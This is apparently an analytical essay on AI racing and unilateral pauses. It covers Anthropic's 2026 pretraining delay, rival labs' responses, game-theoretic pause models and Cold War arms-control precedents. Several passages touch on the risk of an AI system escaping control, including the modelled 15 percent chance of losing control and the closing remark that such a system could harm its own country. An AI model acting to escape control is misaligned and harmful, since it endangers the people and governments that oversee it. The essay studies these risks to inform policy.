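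According to Berkowitz, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

None of these endorsements committed a company to delay anything. Altman did say that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That could have been a real sacrifice, but it isn't a limit on how fast OpenAI improves its models.

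Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Public releases show no sign of a slowdown, but one that began in September might not affect them until the following year. Anthropic may also have done much of the model's training before September, so the new record doesn't prove that the endorsement was empty.

Critics suspected commercial motives. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports the argument that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. These objections apply to a limit that binds every company, but they don't explain why a company would delay its own model while rivals continued, since that puts its lead at risk.

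The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. It encouraged companies to work with outside evaluators, as Amodei had proposed, but it set no limit on speed. Two months later he was still asking for legislation that would set one. Any common rule would require knowing how fast companies are moving and how carefully they work, and the accord might help people find that out. But it gives no company a reason to expect its rivals to slow down.

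### The November delay

Anthropic's latest delay differs from the summer pauses because no accident forced it. Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

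Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model, but most of its other work continued. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the delay does not cover all of the company's research and development, and that customers can still use its current models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment. If those employees stay in their new roles, the transfer could slow capability research even after the delay ends.

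Amodei did not present this as the start of a halt. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would have done in those six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend its time and chips on the later stages of their training. If so, it might have had a gap before the next run anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were being deceptive about this, someone inside would probably expose it. An outside evaluator with access like an employee's could check when Anthropic had planned to start the run, whether it was ready to, and what it did with the chips it had set aside.

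Anthropic might also have needed better security anyway, since a thief who copied the new model would wipe out much of the company's lead. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. One day's price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to other news. A company that has just raised so much money can also withstand a delay more easily than one that still needs to attract investors. A reputation for safety may also help Anthropic win customers and staff.

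### How rivals responded

OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, later the same day. They did not match Anthropic's delay. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They also pointed to OpenAI's September pause, which they said came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter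 AI".

In June, OpenAI had wanted governments to set the rules, but now it was asking labs to agree on limits among themselves. Anthropic's delay probably didn't cause this change. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the perplexity measure the week before, and the company had experienced several alarming accidents of its own since June.

OpenAI's slowdown may instead have influenced Anthropic's. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic wants to move neither too fast nor more slowly than everyone else, and that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground by choosing to slow down. This is only a guess about Anthropic's reasoning, but it fits the models in which a company is more willing to wait when its rival is also moving slowly.

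By December 5, rivals had had less than a week to respond to the announcement, too little time to change a training plan and show the results.

### What so few cases can show

The value of one lab's pause depends partly on q, the probability that rivals also pause. In the earlier example with three labs, the safest lab's pause lowered the risk if q was above 25 percent, or above about 6 percent if the lab would return to the race when nobody followed. The record of developers holding back is far too short to tell whether q exceeds either figure.

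Suppose there had been three perfect trials, in each of which one developer paused and no rival followed. If every value of q had seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that q is above some value x would now be

(1 − x)⁴.

There would still be a 32 percent chance that q is above 25 percent and a 78 percent chance that it is above 6 percent. Someone who began with strong views about how companies behave would have little reason to abandon them.

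The real cases provide even less evidence than three perfect trials would. The summer pauses overlapped, and both companies were reacting to similar accidents. The groups that copied OpenAI's 2019 staged release were not competing for trillion-dollar valuations. The public also hears mostly about restraint that a company chooses to announce or has to explain after an accident. A lab that quietly delays a model could influence its own staff and schedule, but rivals that don't know about the delay can't follow its example.

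These cases are better evidence about which kinds of restraint spread. Other groups copied staged release when they had little to lose by it, and competitors endorsed slower development without committing to it. There is no clear case of a leading company stopping a major training run because a rival had stopped one.

But none of these companies made its rivals the kind of offer Irving describes, in which a lab stops first and resumes if the others don't follow. OpenAI ended its pauses when it was satisfied with its new security measures. Anthropic will decide whether to extend its delay based on its own progress on safety. It has not offered to wait longer if OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wait, so those two companies' decisions in January will show little about how they would respond to such an offer.

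## Is the answer different for a country?

Unlike a company, a government can stop all its country's developers at once, so only foreign developers could take over their work. A halt by the United States could therefore delay the frontier by up to the country's lead over China, which has averaged about seven months. A halt by the leading American company alone could delay it only by that company's lead over the next, which is at most about three months.

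Governments can also act quickly. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Stopping research would be harder than stopping sales, because officials would have to know what the companies were running on their computers.

Unlike a company, a state can also stop its rivals from buying advanced chips, negotiate treaties and threaten to sabotage a foreign data centre. But it has more to fear from falling behind, because it may expect its rival to defeat it in war, whereas a company may go out of business.

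### How far ahead is the United States?

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and thinks American labs lead by six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before.

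The gap in chip production is larger still. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

Parrack argues that this advantage makes it possible to slow down without losing the lead. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29 percent of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

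A country that halted completely would lose more ground. Suppose the United States stopped for a year while China, starting seven months behind, continued at its usual pace. China would end the year five months ahead. If American research then ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, which is Parrack's estimate for labs of equal capability, the United States would catch up in another five and a half months. China would have led for about ten and a half months in total. This might do little harm if AI were an ordinary industry, but it could be disastrous if the leader could use its AI to pull further ahead or disarm its opponent.

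### The case against stopping first

The strongest argument against a lone halt rests on that possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out its assumptions before criticising them:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while others lack it will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
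4. A rival is racing to build AGI, or probably will.

If all four are true, a democracy that stops could leave an authoritarian state in control of everyone's future. That state could abolish free elections and use AI to watch its subjects so closely that nobody could overthrow it. The mistake of stopping might then be impossible to correct. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

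*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited an announcement by the head of Alibaba of a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Supporters of this view may still care about safety but think that a democracy has a better chance of handling the danger, or that defeat is almost as bad as extinction.

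*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly describes a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. But a country with a large lead in data centres doesn't have to use them as fast as possible, and on Parrack's argument, that lead is what would let it slow down.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second and fourth assumptions. A small lead might not bring domination, as discussed earlier, and a country that was losing could attack its rival's data centres before the lead grew. They also thought in 2025 that governments were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans may have misunderstood China's priorities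 and that talk of a race damages cooperation. The evidence about government investment is more than a year old, and Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company has since declared the goal.

Even the winner of a race could lose a great deal. AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would tempt it to strike first and make the enemy more likely to launch on a false alarm. Racing also makes some safety research useless, because tests that reveal a dangerous model help only if the country can stop when it sees the results.

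For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2. If one races alone, it gets 3 instead of 4, the same as if both held back. A country that holds back alone still gets 0.

These changes don't remove the temptation to race. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back now pay the same, and if the rival races, racing still pays 1 instead of 0. The argument therefore depends on a country's choice affecting its rival's. Suppose that the rival will certainly race if the country races, and will race with probability a if the country holds back. Holding back pays more if

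3(1 − a) > 1,

which means that a must be below two thirds. With the original payoffs, a would have to be below one third. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so these fractions are not estimates, but they show how much depends on whether restraint would persuade the other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens.

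A country could also deter its rival. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but they expect it to become less effective as better algorithms reduce the need for huge data centres. It could also start a war if one state wrongly believed another was hiding a project.

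### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, work out how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state prefers to pause. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Four variables determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W.
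- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whoever built the system.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about the capability needed to build superintelligence. When it is high, a small advantage is less likely to decide the race.

If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but becomes less likely to win. Let p be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

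C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1.

If its rival races, it does better by pausing alone when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × p − 1.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). The first threshold is then about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Because the loser gets nothing in this case, a C of 8.9 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. Someone who thinks living under a foreign dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction would choose a C close to zero and would want to race.

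The next table applies the formulas to states with different leads, keeping W and σ the same.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause | Risk if only the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 | 12.3% |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 | 9.3% |
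| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 | 5.7% |

Where two outcomes are stable, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't. In the last row, where one state has a clear lead, the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does once C is above 3.6, and the follower then prefers to pause too. If America's computing advantage gives it that kind of lead, it could bring about a joint pause by pausing first. If only the few months between the countries' models matter, America's position is closer to the first row, where pausing first is worthwhile only if catastrophe is far worse than defeat.

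A smaller prize or more uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive. For evenly matched states, reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races against an equal that pauses then wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82.

The last column shows that when one state pauses alone, the risk is always lower than the 15 percent when both states race. But a "pause" in this model is more like slower, more careful development than a halt, since the pausing state can still win. If that state stopped completely and its rival eventually finished, the risk would be 15 percent again. The formulas therefore support slowing down more strongly than stopping.

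Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their model has only two states, and they expect that adding more would make a stable moratorium less likely. Each state chooses only once, and the race ends when somebody builds superintelligence. The model also treats each state as a single person with one set of interests, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years.

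They argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed, including China. This is evidence of rising concern, but not of how either government compares a catastrophe with defeat by the other. Two evenly matched states will pause together only if both put C above 1.6.

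### Pause first, or slow down and stay ahead?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to be the first to pause AI research and development, and to do so as soon as possible. Lifland set out this position on December 1, 2026, the day after Amodei's second essay. The pause is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government tried to slow China down too.

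This is the national version of Irving's pause, which ends if rivals don't follow. Lifland wants an agreement mainly because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries make their deal in 2029, and all AI research becomes public so that each can see what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not as its best guess about what will happen.

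Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He would slow American companies through legislation, keep export controls and seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

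The two positions are closer than they sound. People on both sides want American companies to slow down, and neither side would let China win. They disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. If one extra year is enough, the United States might get most of that time by using up its lead over China. If ten are needed, it cannot succeed without China's cooperation, and the lead is useful mainly for bargaining.

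Pausing before the talks would use up some of that bargaining power. A four-month pause would cut a seven-month United States lead to three months. If the talks then failed, the United States would have less room to go slowly, as the AI Futures Project's own fallback requires. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile only if it makes an agreement noticeably more likely than an offer to pause together would.

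Worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has since moved to establish with China. A hotline could help each side understand an accident, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

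### What happened when states gave up weapons?

Governments faced similar choices during the Cold War. The table summarises four of them.

| Episode | What the state gave up | Did its rival follow? | Could the rival's compliance be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Its stockpile and all work on offensive weapons | In public, but a secret Soviet programme continued | No, the later treaty had no inspections |
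| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests, for nearly three years | Yes, until the Soviet Union resumed | Yes for large tests, but not reliably for small underground ones |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests, for almost 19 months | No | Mostly, using seismometers |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | Thousands of deployed short-range weapons | Yes, within eight days | Hardly, as there were no inspections |

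President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little military strength. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Nixon's decision removed the danger of a similar accident in an American weapons laboratory but did not stop the Soviet programme.

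It also did not convince everyone that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Without inspections, a country that really has stopped may still fail to reassure a rival.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, but the United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. All three stopped in early November, soon after talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. Their informal moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing at short notice. The United States resumed two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made.

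The burst of Soviet tests resembles the sudden jump that critics of an AI pause fear, since the Soviet Union had kept preparing during the moratorium. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union gave the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming. Yet the talks continued, and in 1963 the three original powers signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

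Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. American officials said they needed tests to keep their weapons reliable, and that the Soviet Union was giving up little because it had just finished a busy series of its own. People likewise doubted that Anthropic was giving up much with its delay in November 2026. But the Soviet halt did improve verification. In 1986 Gorbachev's government let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and the United States followed a year later.

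The quickest response came in 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5. Both leaders wanted the cuts anyway. The weapons had lost much of their military purpose as the Cold War ended, and after a failed coup in August, both men feared that the Soviet government might lose control of warheads spread across a disintegrating country. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its promises.

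These cases give the AI Futures Project's plan modest support. When a state showed restraint first, its rival matched it promptly only once, in 1991. The unilateral test halts of 1958 and 1985 failed at first, though joint restraint followed about seven months after the first and seven years after the second. The United States couldn't wait seven years for China to follow if its own lead were seven months. It would need at least an informal joint halt early in the talks, as in 1958, because the test-ban treaty itself took almost five years.

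The same cases count against Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible, at least if he means that rivals could never keep one. Two hostile superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without a treaty. His fear of authoritarian states has better support, since the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons for two decades while the United States complied.

### How far does the comparison go?

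AI differs most from these weapons in how much a state would give up by stopping. A country that stopped nuclear tests still had thousands of warheads, and one that destroyed its anthrax could still threaten nuclear retaliation. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, existing weapons might not protect a country that had stopped developing it. States have also found it easiest to give up weapons they no longer valued much, but both countries expect AI to become more valuable.

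Checking compliance would probably be harder than detecting a nuclear explosion but easier than finding a secret biological laboratory, because frontier training currently needs huge data centres, which outsiders can study in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They then estimated how much power its computers could use and worked out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

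The range for that figure runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so a country could hide a large change in the number of chips. A photograph of a roof also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the sites or to records from the chips.

Dasdan compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and judges the conditions for coordination to be worse on most of them. This is a qualitative assessment from one researcher's preliminary paper, but some of the difficulties are plain. Private companies build the most advanced systems, the same models have many civilian uses, and other countries could continue developing AI after the United States and China stopped.

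Restraint is easier to justify with AI than with nuclear weapons in one respect. A nuclear arsenal mainly threatens other countries until somebody uses it, whereas an AI system that escapes control could first harm the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason not to cheat. But Soviet leaders had a similar reason after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and they kept their biological weapons programme going for more than another decade.
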